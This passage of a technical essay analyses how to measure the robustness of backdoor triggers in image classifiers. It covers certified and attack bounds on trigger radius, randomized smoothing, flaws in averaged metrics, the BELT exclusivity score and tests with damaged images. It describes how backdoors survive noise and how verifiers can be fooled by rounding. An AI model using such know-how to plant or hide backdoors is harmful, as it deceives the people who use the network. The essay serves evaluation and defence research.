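| 0.346 | No change does | 0.346 and 0.497 |
| 0.421 | No change does | 0.421 and 0.497 |
| 0.459 | No change does | 0.459 and 0.497 |

Four queries reduce the uncertainty from about 0.61 to 0.04, and the interval still contains the true value of 0.485. Its lower end is a certified lower bound and its upper end is an attack upper bound. Every row gives a correct interval, so someone who runs out of time can report the current one. Timeouts are common, and *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues) reduced the delay by testing several sizes at once and using the first answer to arrive.

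Brackets can also be used to compare backdoors. If one trigger's radius lies between 0.2 and 0.5 and another's between 0.6 and 0.9, the second radius is definitely larger. If the brackets overlap, they don't establish which radius is larger.

Exact verification is hard because the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, as Brau and colleagues note. A proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows a fast method for finding one in every case, and such a method would also solve a huge family of other hard problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that turns logical formulas into verification problems. For each formula, the task is to determine whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes it true. Each variable becomes a network input between 0 and 1. One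 part of the network calculates whether the formula holds, and another penalises inputs other than 0 and 1. The outputs meet the benchmark's conditions only if the formula has a solution, so a verifier that was always fast would also be a fast solver for these formulas.

A small trigger region makes the problem easier. A query over the white square has 27 free numbers, compared with 3,072 for the whole image. With the rest of the image fixed, more ReLUs stay on one side of zero for every allowed input, so the verifier can treat them as linear. Dividing the input ranges also becomes more practical.

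A small region also makes it easier to work with different norms. Verifiers commonly use L∞, which gives each free number its own range. If no change with an L∞ size up to 0.1 flips the label, no change with an L2 size up to 0.1 does either, because the L2 size is never smaller than the L∞ size. A counterexample of L∞ size 0.1 has an L2 size of at most 0.1 × √27 ≈ 0.52 in the square, compared with 5.5 for the whole image, so converting between the two norms loses much less when the region is small. For L1, Carlini and colleagues had to add a ReLU for each of the 784 pixels in a handwritten digit, while the white square would need 27.

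None of this makes verification easy, since even a change to one pixel can affect units throughout a deep network.

### How large a network can current verifiers handle?

The annual verification competition gives a rough idea of how large a network the tools can handle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on the July 2026 event, lists networks with between 100 and 138 million parameters. The largest is a VGG-16 network for photographs with 150,528 input numbers. Kaulen and colleagues explain that its queries range from changes to a single pixel to changes to the whole image. The queries that change only a few pixels closely resemble a trigger-radius query, except that the benchmark picks its pixels at random. These are the problems that the competition set, and the tools may not have solved all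 of them.

The CIFAR-100 networks are closer to those used in backdoor research. They have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and the larger of the two is almost identical to ResNet-18. Each query has a 100-second limit. However, the networks' designers used a verifier's bounds during training, which tends to make a network easier to verify, so an ordinary backdoored ResNet-18 would probably be harder to verify.

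Bosman and colleagues allowed changes to the whole image and found that complete verification required too much computation to give dependable results for their convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They also say that current verifiers don't scale to the most advanced networks, which can have billions of parameters. Verification can still work on networks of moderate size. In the main track of the 2025 competition, the winning tool settled 2,575 queries, 1,493 with proofs and 1,082 with counterexamples.

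Nobody appears to have published a certified trigger radius, though the literature on backdoors is large and may contain one. Certifying a radius looks feasible for a nine-pixel patch and a small convolutional network. Even if the verifier timed out on many images, a lower bound for the rest would show how far the published search results could exceed the true radius.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing, which Brau and colleagues credit to Cohen and colleagues, builds a new classifier that runs the original network on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. This avoids analysing the network's internal structure.

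To restrict the method to a trigger, we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the 27 numbers in the white square and leave the rest of the image alone. Let pA be the probability that the original network labels a noisy copy "truck", and pB the probability of the next most common label. The smoothed classifier keeps the label "truck" under any change inside the square with an L2 size below

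R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, the value that such a variable falls below with probability 0.99.

The formula comes from the worst case. A change of size s to the square moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by s. This does the most damage when the copies labelled "truck" all lie on the side that the cloud moves away from. Even then, the probability of "truck" is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − s/σ), and the probability of the runner-up is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + s/σ). "Truck" stays ahead until the two bounds are equal, at s = R.

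With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 0.58. We have to estimate the probabilities from samples, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the label "truck", we can be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 0.62. If 100,000 copies all receive that label, the radius rises to about 0.95.

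The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, as Brau and colleagues stress. The original network might label 99% of noisy triggers "truck" and still switch to "dog" after one carefully chosen change of size 0.1. The smoothed classifier could therefore have a certified radius of 0.58 even when an attack gives an upper bound of 0.1 for the original. The certified radius isn't a lower bound for the original network, but it is useful if people will use the smoothed classifier. Some certified defences also add noise during training, but they address whether poisoned data can plant a working backdoor in the first place.

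### When arithmetic undermines a proof

Verifiers usually analyse an ideal network that calculates with exact real numbers. But computers round, so the order of operations can affect the answer. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (2^53 + 1) - 2^53 gives 0, while (2^53 - 2^53) + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors may change the order of additions from one run to the next.

Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier can be sound for the ideal network and still give wrong bounds for the network that actually runs. They also built networks whose behaviour depended on the hardware and software running them, and every verifier they tested failed to bound that behaviour correctly. Verifying in exact arithmetic doesn't solve the problem, because the deployed network would still round. An earlier paper, *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, showed that rounding errors can make a verifier's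 calculated robustness radically different from the real value.

Upper bounds from attacks are vulnerable too, though less seriously. Kaulen and colleagues report that some counterexamples in the 2025 competition violated the stated property on one machine but not on another. For 2026, the organisers specified the software used to check counterexamples, but Ladner and colleagues say that this can't settle borderline cases for every implementation. Someone measuring a trigger radius can largely avoid the problem by pushing the change slightly past the boundary, which makes the upper bound slightly larger.

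Rounding would probably change the certified trigger radius of an honestly trained network negligibly. But whoever planted a backdoor wanted to deceive the network's users, and might also exploit the differences between the ideal network and the deployed one. A certificate should therefore specify the numerical precision, software and hardware it covers. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic as one possible remedy, because its rounding errors have known limits that a proof can account for.

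## What does averaging the radius over a dataset show and hide?

A trigger radius describes one triggered image, so describing a whole backdoor means combining many radii. Zhu and colleagues average them. Their Definition 2 takes n images from the source class, inserts the trigger into each and computes

r_t ≈ (r(x′₁) + r(x′₂) + … + r(x′ₙ)) / n

This is the mean trigger radius, which they call the overall trigger effective radius. They write ≈ because they treat the average as an estimate for all triggered inputs, including images outside the dataset. They averaged over all of CIFAR-10, both training and test images.

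### Which images enter the average

The definition uses only source-class images, but the measurement uses the full dataset, which contains all ten classes. If the backdoor makes the network classify any image as a truck, the source class could reasonably mean the other nine classes, which make up 54,000 of the 60,000 images. Zhu and colleagues don't say how they handled the 6,000 truck images.

A truck can have an infinite radius, which would make the whole average infinite. A search program would probably record a large finite number instead, such as 5.2, the L2 size of turning the whole square from white to black. If every other image had a radius of 0.5, including the trucks at 5.2 would raise the mean from 0.5 to 0.97.

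Images on which the trigger fails can also distort the mean. Suppose a trigger works on 90% of images, with a radius of 0.5 on each. Leaving out the failures gives a mean of 0.5, and counting them as zero gives 0.45. Definition 1, read literally, assigns each failure the radius of the correct answer. If that radius is 2, the mean is 0.65, so the failures make the backdoor look more robust. Zero is the most sensible value for a failure, because the mean then equals the attack success rate times the average radius on the images where the trigger works. The choice hardly matters when the success rate is close to 100%, but it would for a backdoor that fine-tuning has partly removed.

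Including training images in the average is a smaller concern. The network learned the backdoor from some of these images with the trigger already on them, so it may be unusually confident about them. Zhu and colleagues typically poisoned 3,000 images, which is 6% of the training set and 5% of the full dataset. Even if those images had twice the radius of the rest, they would raise the mean by only 5%.

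### The mean as an area

Let S(ε) be the share of triggered inputs on which no change up to size ε breaks the trigger. Plotted against ε, it gives a curve that starts high and falls as the permitted change grows. The mean trigger radius is the area under this curve:

mean trigger radius = ∫ S(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to infinity

The mean radius over a dataset equals the area under a curve that shows, for each ε, the fraction of images with a radius above ε. For a single image with a radius of 0.5, the curve is 1 up to ε = 0.5 and 0 from there on, so the area is 0.5. A dataset's curve is the average of its images' curves, so its area is the average of their radii. For three images with radii of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the curve is 1 up to 0.2, 2/3 up to 0.5 and 1/3 up to 0.8. The area is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5, which is the mean radius. If images on which the trigger fails are given a radius of zero, the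 curve starts at the attack success rate.

Two backdoors with the same mean radius can hold on very different shares of inputs when changed by the same amount ε. Suppose one has a radius of 0.5 on every image, while another has a radius of 0.05 on half the images and 0.95 on the other half, so both means are 0.5. At ε = 0.1, the first backdoor holds on all inputs and the second on half. At ε = 0.6, the first holds on none and the second still holds on half. Which backdoor is more robust therefore depends on ε, and the mean doesn't show this.

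The mean does put some limits on the curve. Inputs with radii above ε contribute more than ε each to the total, so S(ε) can't exceed the mean divided by ε. With a mean of 0.5, at most half the inputs can withstand every change up to size 1. There is also a minimum if no radius exceeds some value C:

S(ε) ≥ (mean − ε) / (C − ε)

For the white square, the upper bound C on the radius is about 5.2 in the L2 norm, because restoring the original pixels never takes a larger change. A mean radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees only that at least about 8% of inputs withstand every change up to size 0.1.

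Even that weak guarantee requires the true mean. Zhu and colleagues averaged attack upper bounds, which gives only an upper bound on the mean. Their averages can therefore limit the share of inputs that withstand a change of size ε, but they can't establish a minimum share. The averages also can't reliably rank two attacks with similar means, because the search may overshoot the true radius more on one network than on the other. Averaging certified lower bounds, with zero for each image on which the verifier times out, would give a lower bound on the mean.

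### Distributions measured on clean images

Bosman and colleagues argue for reporting the whole distribution of radii. They mainly criticize robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a network classifies correctly under any change up to a size ε chosen in advance. Robust accuracy is a single point on a curve like S(ε), and it doesn't show whether inputs passed narrowly or comfortably. A mean radius doesn't require choosing ε, but it also hides how the radii are spread.

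One study used a verifier to find each image's "critical ε", the largest L∞ change that provably leaves its label correct. It tested 12 fully connected networks that classify MNIST digits, using only images that each network already classified correctly. For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test supported the hypothesis that the critical ε values follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve.

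Log-normal distributions have a long right tail, which pulls the mean above the typical value. Suppose trigger radii were log-normal with a mean of 0.5, and their natural logarithms had a standard deviation of 1. The median radius would be 0.30, and about 69% of images would have a radius below the mean. At ε = 0.1, the trigger would hold on 87% of images, compared with 100% for the uniform backdoor and 50% for the split backdoor, which both have the same mean radius.

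Trigger radii may not be log-normal. A trigger radius can be no larger than the change that restores the original pixels, whereas a log-normal distribution has no upper limit. Bosman and colleagues also found that the log-normal pattern generally failed for convolutional networks, the type that Zhu and colleagues used. Radii might vary less for a patch trigger than for clean images, because the pixels inside the square are identical in every triggered image. In the earlier linear example, the radius is the margin divided by 3, so the radii differ only because the rest of the image changes the margin.

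Bosman and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the radii of training and test images, which gives some support to pooling them when measuring trigger radii, although their networks had no backdoors. They also found that images that were robust on one network tended to be robust on others, though the correlation was weaker for test images and had exceptions. If the same is true of triggered images, it would be better to compare two backdoors on the same photographs, one photograph at a time, because some of the difference between their means might otherwise come from the choice of photographs.

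Bosman and colleagues released their software as a package in which users can replace the images, the property to verify and the verifier. Users could therefore adapt it to changes inside a trigger region, and a nine-pixel patch on a small network would be a reasonable place to start.

### The case against average certified radius

Randomized smoothing gives each image a certified radius, and researchers often rank training methods by the average, counting misclassified images as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that the field should abandon this measure. They looked at ten papers from major conferences that customised a model and claimed the best results to date. Seven based the claim on the average alone, without showing better certified accuracy at every radius.

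A useless classifier can provably have an arbitrarily large average certified radius. A classifier that always answers "dog" never changes its answer, so its certified radius on images of dogs grows without limit as the number of noisy copies increases. Its radius on all other images is zero, but the average still grows without limit.

The average also rises far more from improvements on easy images than on hard ones. Raising the share of noisy copies that the network classifies correctly from 99% to 99.9% adds about as much to an image's radius as raising it from 0% to 76%. To show that this matters in practice, Sun and colleagues focused training on easy images. They dropped the hard images partway through training, showed the network the easy ones more often and searched for noise that would still fool it on them. This gave the highest average radius on CIFAR-10 of any method they compared.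 The table shows certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network provably classifies correctly within each radius, for noise with σ = 0.5.

| L2 radius | Ordinary training with noise | Training focused on easy images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.7% | 59.3% |
| 0.25 | 57.6% | 54.8% |
| 0.50 | 45.7% | 49.6% |
| 1.00 | 23.7% | 38.9% |
| 1.75 | 4.8% | 23.0% |
| **Average certified radius** | **0.562** | **0.760** |

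Ordinary training is better at small radii and worse at large ones, but the network that misclassifies more images has the better average. These results also illustrate the area identity. Joining all the published points with straight lines, including several that the table omits, gives areas of 0.564 and 0.759.

The ranking can also depend on how many noisy copies of each image are used. Sun and colleagues compare a classifier that always gives the same answer with one that is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every image, using two equally common classes and σ = 1. With 50 noisy copies per image, the constant classifier has the higher average radius, 0.565 to 0.544. With 100 copies it has the lower average, 0.750 to 0.756, and with 200 it has the higher one again, 0.913 to 0.909.

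Much of this criticism applies to the mean trigger radius. A network that labels everything "truck" has an attack success rate of 100% and an infinite mean trigger radius, but no backdoor. Checking clean accuracy would expose it. The problem is harder to notice when the network mistakes only some clean dogs for trucks. Their triggered versions may have very large radii, because the prediction doesn't depend on the square. Definition 2 selects images by their true class, so it leaves these dogs in the average. Excluding every image that receives the target label without the trigger would remove them.

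In smoothing, easy images raise the average radius far out of proportion because the formula that converts probabilities into radii rises steeply near 100%. This effect carries over less directly to a trigger radius measured by a search, which is already a distance and needs no such conversion. Large radii still contribute more than small ones, as in any average.

Computation also affects trigger radii. A longer search can lower an attack upper bound but never raise it, whereas more noisy copies usually raise a smoothed classifier's certified radius. Comparisons between two backdoors should therefore use the same search effort for both, and repeating them with more effort can show whether the order changes.

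For comparisons with a fixed computing budget, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting certified accuracy at several radii. The equivalent for a backdoor is the curve S(ε). A backdoor whose true curve is above another's at every ε tolerates more change, but if the curves cross, which backdoor tolerates more depends on ε. A curve made from attack upper bounds can overestimate the true curve but not underestimate it, so it needs the same caution as the mean.

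### Comparing the mean with the clean radius

A mean trigger radius of 0.5 is hard to interpret on its own. Zhu and colleagues compare the trigger radius with the radius of the network's ordinary task, plotting the ratio of the two for several attacks before and after modifying the poisoned data. Their modification lowered the ratio, bringing the trigger radius closer to the ordinary task's radius.

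The paper is inconsistent about which radius is larger. Section VII says that the trigger radius was always much greater for BadNets, but Section VI says it was smaller. The introduction reports that backdoors often withstood more noise than the ordinary task did, which agrees with Section VII, so the ordering in Section VI is probably a mistake.

A more serious problem is that the published paper never defines the "primary task effective radius". An earlier version estimated the ordinary task's robustness with "obstructed robustness". If the search for the clean radius could change the whole image while the search for the trigger radius could change only the trigger region, the two radii in the ratio aren't comparable. The mismatch would make the trigger look more robust relative to the ordinary task, because restricting a search never lowers the radius.

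The linear classifier from earlier shows how large the effect can be. It scores "truck" 1.5 higher than "dog" with the trigger and 1.5 lower without it. The weights have an L2 norm of 3 inside the trigger region and 5 over the whole image.

| Where changes are allowed | Trigger radius | Clean radius | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger region for both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Whole image for both | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
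| Region for trigger, whole image for clean | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.67 |

The two inputs are equally far from the boundary, so the trigger's apparent advantage in the last row comes entirely from the mismatched searches. This apparent advantage could be larger or smaller for a deep network.

Searching the whole image for both radii gives a better comparison than searching only the trigger region for both. If only the trigger region's nine pixels can change, the easiest way to get a clean photograph of a dog classified as "truck" may be to draw something like the trigger. The clean radius would then partly measure the backdoor instead of the ordinary task. Both searches should use the same network, photographs, norm and search effort. The radius inside the trigger region is still worth reporting separately.

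The average ratio of trigger radius to clean radius also depends on how it is calculated. Suppose two photographs both have a trigger radius of 0.5, and their clean radii are 0.1 and 0.9. Dividing the mean trigger radius by the mean clean radius gives 1, but averaging the two individual ratios gives about 2.8. Listing the ratio for each photograph avoids the ambiguity. If both radii come from searches, however, each may be too high by a different amount, so even an individual ratio is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true ratio.

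### Could noise disable only the trigger?

Zhu and colleagues compare the two radii because, they argue, a backdoor would be easy to defeat if its trigger radius were smaller than the clean radius. A defender could add noise to every input at a level between the two, which would disable the trigger without changing the predictions on clean images.

Comparing the mean radii is a reasonable rough guide to whether some noise level can break the trigger without altering clean predictions, but it isn't enough to show that such a level exists. Suppose every clean radius is 0.6, while half of the trigger radii are 0.05 and half are 0.95, so their mean is 0.5. A change of size 0.55 can't alter any clean prediction, but it also can't break the trigger on half of the images. Now suppose every trigger radius is 0.5, while half of the clean radii are 0.1 and half are 1.1. The means are still 0.5 and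 0.6, and a change of size 0.55 could break the trigger on every image, but it could also alter half of the clean predictions. For a single size to break every trigger and leave every clean prediction unchanged, the largest trigger radius must be smaller than the smallest clean radius.

The defender also doesn't know where the trigger is, so the noise has to cover the whole image, and the relevant radius is the whole-image one. Random noise larger than that radius may still leave the trigger working, because the radius describes only the most damaging change.

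## Does a small radius mean that an altered trigger usually fails?

No, a random change as large as the trigger radius will often leave the trigger working, and so will some carefully chosen changes that are much larger. We also need to know the largest change after which the trigger can still work, and how often it works after the kind of damage that occurs to images in practice, to describe its tolerance. Training can narrow a trigger's tolerance, but it may reduce some of these quantities without reducing the others.

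### The smallest and largest changes

With a single white pixel as the trigger, the linear classifier from earlier scores "truck" 1.5 higher than "dog". The weights on the pixel's red, green and blue values are 2, 2 and 1. The L2 radius is 0.5, but a change of that size breaks the trigger only if it alters the three colours in the right proportions.

Switching the blue off entirely is a change of size 1, twice the radius, but it lowers the margin by only 1, so the label is still "truck". If red also falls by 0.25, the two labels tie. The total change is then √(1² + 0.25²) ≈ 1.03. Because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, no larger change leaves "truck" in the lead.

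This trigger therefore still works after every change smaller than 0.5 and fails after every change larger than 1.03. Between those sizes, the result depends on the direction of the change. The largest change after which the trigger still works has size 1.03, which *BELT* calls the trigger upper bound.

For a deep network, both the radius and the largest change that leaves the trigger working have to be estimated by search. The search can overestimate the radius, and it can underestimate the largest surviving change by missing a larger one.

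### Why random noise is less damaging

Suppose the trigger is the white square, and the decision boundary is flat and lies 0.5 away from the triggered image. We add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of the square's 27 numbers, ignoring the limits on pixel values. The noise typically has an L2 size of about 0.1 × √27 ≈ 0.52, slightly more than the radius of 0.5.

Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary brings the image closer to it. That part is a single Gaussian number with a standard deviation of 0.1. It has to exceed 0.5, or five standard deviations, to change the label, and the probability of that is Φ(−5), or about 3 in 10 million. The noise in the other 26 directions makes up nearly all of the noise's size, but it doesn't affect the label because it runs parallel to the boundary.

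The shape of the boundary matters as much as its distance. In the worst case for a given radius, the images on which the trigger works form a ball around the triggered image, so every change larger than the radius breaks the trigger. A flat boundary is the other extreme. The table shows how often the same noise breaks the trigger for each shape.

| Trigger radius | Failures with a flat boundary | Failures with a ball-shaped region |
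|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Practically none | 0.08% |
| 0.50 | 0.00003% | 57% |
| 0.25 | 0.6% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.10 | 16% | Practically all |
| 0.05 | 31% | Practically all |

With a flat boundary, even a tiny radius can't make the trigger fail more than half the time, because half of all random changes point away from the boundary. Knowing only that the radius is 0.5, we can place the failure rate anywhere between almost zero and 57%. A large radius is more informative, because if it is well above the typical size of the noise, the trigger will nearly always survive, whatever the shape of the boundary. But that guarantee requires a certified lower bound on the radius, which a search can't provide.

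The table also shows why a noise test is a poor way to compare radii. If the boundary is flat, testing a thousand noisy copies would almost certainly produce no failures at a radius of 0.5, and about six at a radius of 0.25. Someone looking only at the success rates, 100% and 99.4%, might conclude that the two triggers were equally tolerant.

### A definition that allows exceptions

The looser requirement of Abad and colleagues, that most small changes leave the target label in place, fits random noise better than the trigger radius does. Formally, they call a trigger robust on an image x if there is some size ε above zero for which

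P(f(π(x) + δ) = y_t, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − η

Here π(x) is the triggered image, y_t is the target label, δ is a random change and η is the small share of exceptions allowed.

They say that a trigger could not be both robust in this sense and close to the clean image in a space of few dimensions, but that this combination is "not exceptional" in a space of many. A random change becomes much less likely to cross a boundary as the number of dimensions grows. If a flat boundary lies at a distance of 0.5 and a change is chosen uniformly at random from all those of size up to 1, the chance of crossing is 25% for a trigger that consists of one number. It falls to 16% for the three numbers of a single pixel, about 0.25% for the 27 numbers of the white square, and practically zero for all 3,072 numbers in the image.

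Taken literally, the definition is weak because it requires only some ε above zero. Every trigger with a positive radius meets that requirement, since no change smaller than the radius can break the trigger. The definition becomes informative once someone sets ε to the size of a realistic disturbance and specifies how to draw δ. Abad and colleagues leave the norm open because a disturbance that is small in one norm may be large in another. They also assume that triggers are robust without measuring their robustness, arguing that any backdoor meant for real use has to withstand compression and resizing.

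### Exclusivity

*BELT* converts the largest surviving change into a score called exclusivity. The score is meant to be high when only close copies of the trigger work. (The paper's abstract words this the opposite way, but its formula is clear.) For one triggered image,

exclusivity = 1 − (‖δ_max‖ / ‖δ_b‖)^(R√N)

Here δ_max is the largest surviving change, δ_b is the largest change that the pixel range permits, R is the width of that range and N is the number of values in the trigger. We find δ_b by moving each value to the farther end of its range, so 0.2 rises to 1 and 0.9 falls to 0. The score for a backdoor is the average over 100 triggered images, with the size of each change measured in the L2 norm.

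Two triggers can have the same radius and very different exclusivity. For the white pixel with weights 2, 2 and 1, the largest surviving change is 1.03 and the largest possible change, to black, is √3 ≈ 1.73. The exponent is also √3, so the exclusivity is 1 − (1.03/1.73)^1.73, or about 59%. If the weights are instead 3, 0 and 0, the weight vector still has length 3, so the radius is still 0.5. But green and blue no longer affect the trigger, so it still works when both have gone to zero and red has fallen by almost 0.5. The largest surviving change is therefore √(1 + 1 + 0.25) = 1.5, and the exclusivity is only 22%.

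*BELT* measured exclusivity for an ordinary BadNets backdoor and for two backdoors trained to respond to a narrower range of triggers. The attacker controls only the training data for one of the narrower backdoors and the whole training process for the other. All three networks are ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, and the trigger is a six-by-six patch of random pixels. The values in the last column come from applying the formula to the published distances.

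| Backdoor | Attack success rate | Largest surviving change found | Reported exclusivity | Exclusivity from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.00% | 7.76 | 0.00% | 0% |
| Narrowed, control of data only | 99.98% | 6.68 | 84.55% | 79% |
| Narrowed, control of training | 100.00% | 6.36 | 87.09% | 87% |

The distances are fairly similar, even though the exclusivity scores differ greatly. The ordinary backdoor has an exclusivity of zero, which means that its largest surviving change equals the largest possible change, so the largest possible change must also be about 7.76. The second narrowed backdoor's largest surviving change is 6.36, which is 18% lower (6.36/7.76 ≈ 0.82). The patch has 6 × 6 × 3 = 108 values, each ranging from 0 to 1, so the exponent is √108 ≈ 10.4. Raising 0.82 to that power gives about 0.13, and subtracting this from 1 gives an exclusivity of 87%.

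Most of that score comes from the exponent. For the smaller white square, which has 27 values, the exponent is 5.2, and the same 18% fall would give a score of 64%. *BELT* includes the exponent to allow for differences in trigger size and pixel range, but the exponent also makes the score hard to interpret. An exclusivity of 87% does not mean that 87% of altered triggers fail, or that the trigger tolerates only 13% of the possible change.

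For the first narrowed backdoor, the ratio is 6.68/7.76 ≈ 0.86, which gives an exclusivity of 79%, but the paper reports 84.55%. Variation in the ratio between images can't explain the gap. It would bring the average score below 79%, because raising the ratios to a high power gives extra weight to the largest ones. The two figures may come from different training runs.

The attack can survive a change of 6.36, which is very large. If the values in the patch and in the photograph are both spread evenly between 0 and 1, restoring the original pixels, which removes the trigger, takes a change of about √(108/6) ≈ 4.2. The radius of the narrowed backdoor on a typical image is therefore at most about 4.2, even though the attack still works after some change about 1.5 times that size.

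### How reliable is the largest surviving change?

To find the largest change to the trigger that still activates the backdoor, *BELT* alters the trigger step by step and tries to minimise the sum of two terms. The first term rises as the network becomes less confident in the target label. The second is the distance between the current alteration and the most extreme one, δ_b. When the target label scores well above the others, the program gives more weight to the second term, which pushes the alteration further.

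The paper also reports three simpler searches on the same backdoors, two of which reversed the ranking. The simplest, which rewards large changes without steering them towards δ_b, found surviving changes of 5.13 for the ordinary backdoor and 6.19 and 6.09 for the narrowed ones, which made the ordinary backdoor look the least tolerant of the three. The full search found a surviving change of 7.76 for the ordinary backdoor, so the simplest search had underestimated the distance by about a third.

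The full search may have missed larger changes for the narrowed backdoors too. If so, their true exclusivity is lower than the published scores. The ordinary backdoor's distance is already at the limit of 7.76, but the true distances for the narrowed ones could be anywhere between the published values and that limit. A true distance could even be smaller than the reported one, because the published algorithm returns the size of its final alteration without checking that the network still gives the target label.

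Exclusivity also varies for reasons unrelated to narrowing. An ordinary BadNets backdoor scored 0% on CIFAR-10 but 34.01% on TinyImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes, where the researchers used a different network design. Narrowing raised the score much more for some attacks than for others. On CIFAR-10, the Blended backdoor rose from 0.99% to at most 20.06%. ISSBA, which hides a faint pattern that differs from image to image, rose from 21.98% to only 27.33%. All of these backdoors had attack success rates above 97%, so the success rate of the exact trigger is a poor guide to a backdoor's exclusivity.

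### Tests with damaged images

Damaging triggered images and counting the failures is the most direct way to test whether an altered trigger usually fails. Zhu and colleagues did this for two ResNet-101 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one with an ordinary BadNets backdoor and one with a backdoor trained using the modification that reduced the trigger radius in their other experiments. They used a standard benchmark of 15 kinds of image damage, each at five levels of severity. The table gives attack success rates for the three kinds reported in their main text.

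| Damage | Backdoor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Ordinary | 91.2% | 88.7% | 85.6% | 81.0% | 74.6% |
| | Narrowed | 90.0% | 88.2% | 84.9% | 78.7% | 69.2% |
| Contrast | Ordinary | 70.0% | 55.2% | 16.8% | 8.9% | 6.9% |
| | Narrowed | 76.6% | 59.4% | 33.2% | 16.9% | 13.6% |
| JPEG compression | Ordinary | 71.4% | 61.2% | 59.2% | 44.3% | 39.2% |
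| | Narrowed | 69.4% | 64.1% | 60.1% | 50.9% | 42.5% |

The narrowed backdoor did better in 9 of the 15 comparisons, including all five for contrast, and worse in 6, including all five for brightness. If a smaller radius made a trigger fragile in everyday use, the narrowed backdoor should have done worse in all 15. Zhu and colleagues also say that the two networks performed comparably under most of the 15 kinds of damage.

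The comparison uses only one network of each kind, and retraining either one might change its success rate by more than the smaller gaps in the table. The table doesn't give the networks' radii, so the claim that the second network has the smaller radius rests on the other experiments. The largest gap, 33.2% against 16.8%, is unlikely to be sampling error, but with a single pair of networks we can't tell whether the modification caused it. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that narrowing a trigger's tolerance must make it fail under ordinary damage.

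A trigger can also be fragile without any narrowing. At the two highest levels of contrast damage, the ordinary backdoor succeeded less than 10% of the time, which is no better than choosing one of the ten labels at random. The success rate depended much more on the kind of damage than on which of the two backdoors the network had.

*BELT* tested its narrowed backdoors by adding Gaussian noise to the whole image. As the standard deviation rose from 0 to 0.05, the first backdoor's success rate fell from 99.98% to 90.54%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.85% to 69.79%. The second backdoor showed the same trend, and in both networks the success rate stayed above clean accuracy as the noise increased. Noise would therefore have made either network misclassify many clean images before it disabled the trigger.

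The strongest noise had a typical L2 size of about 0.52 inside the patch and 2.8 over the whole image. If every triggered image were equally far from a flat boundary, a success rate of 90.54% would imply a distance of only about 0.066, roughly a fortieth of the noise's size over the whole image. This is not an estimate of the radius, because real boundaries curve and images vary. But a trigger with a tiny radius could still work nine times out of ten under noise that damages a quarter of the clean predictions. *BELT* describes this test only for narrowed backdoors, so we can't tell whether an ordinary one would have tolerated the noise better.

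### How consistent are predictions around a triggered image?

In *Backdoor Smoothing*, Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020) used noise to test how stable predictions are near triggered images. They found that predictions were usually more stable there than around clean images, even though an image of a dog with a small patch is still close to ordinary images of dogs.

For each image, they made 250 copies with random Gaussian noise and recorded the share p_k that received each label k. They then calculated the entropy of these shares:

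W = −Σ p_k log p_k

W, called "wobbliness", is zero if every copy receives the same label. If 90% are labeled "truck" and 10% "dog", W is about 0.33, using natural logarithms. If the copies are spread evenly over ten labels, W reaches its maximum of about 2.3.

In a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, W was much lower for images with a working trigger than for clean images, especially when the noise was weak. A pattern that the network had not seen in training did not have this effect, which suggests that the effect depends on the learned association and that pasting a shape over part of the image is not enough to cause it.

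Across 17 networks trained on CIFAR-10, more successful backdoors also had more consistent predictions around their triggered images, with a correlation of −0.77 between the success rate and the average W. A well-learned trigger may lead the network to ignore most other features, including noise, which would explain this pattern. But a correlation across networks can't show that greater consistency causes the success.

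Grosse and colleagues stopped training the CIFAR-10 networks early to avoid overfitting, at only about 60% accuracy on clean images. The low accuracy may exaggerate the contrast between clean and triggered images, since if a network often misclassifies clean images, its predictions for them may also change easily. The triggers, by contrast, worked more than 99% of the time in most of these networks.

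Stable predictions are also not unique to planted triggers. Grosse and colleagues used Neural Cleanse to construct patterns that force one label on many images, and these patterns also made predictions stable, even in networks without a backdoor. A low W doesn't imply a large radius either. If a flat boundary is only 2.5 standard deviations away, about 99.4% of noisy copies keep their label and W is about 0.04. The noise over a whole CIFAR-10 image is then about 22 times as large as the distance to the boundary.

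### Stronger and weaker triggers

Unlike random noise, many real alterations change a trigger in a particular direction. Fading a sticker moves the trigger towards the clean image, and printing it in bolder colours moves it away. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, studied such changes by training networks on triggers of one intensity and testing them on triggers of another. Depending on the attack, intensity meant the opacity or size of a patch, the strength of a wave pattern or the amount of warping. They tested seven attacks on four image datasets.

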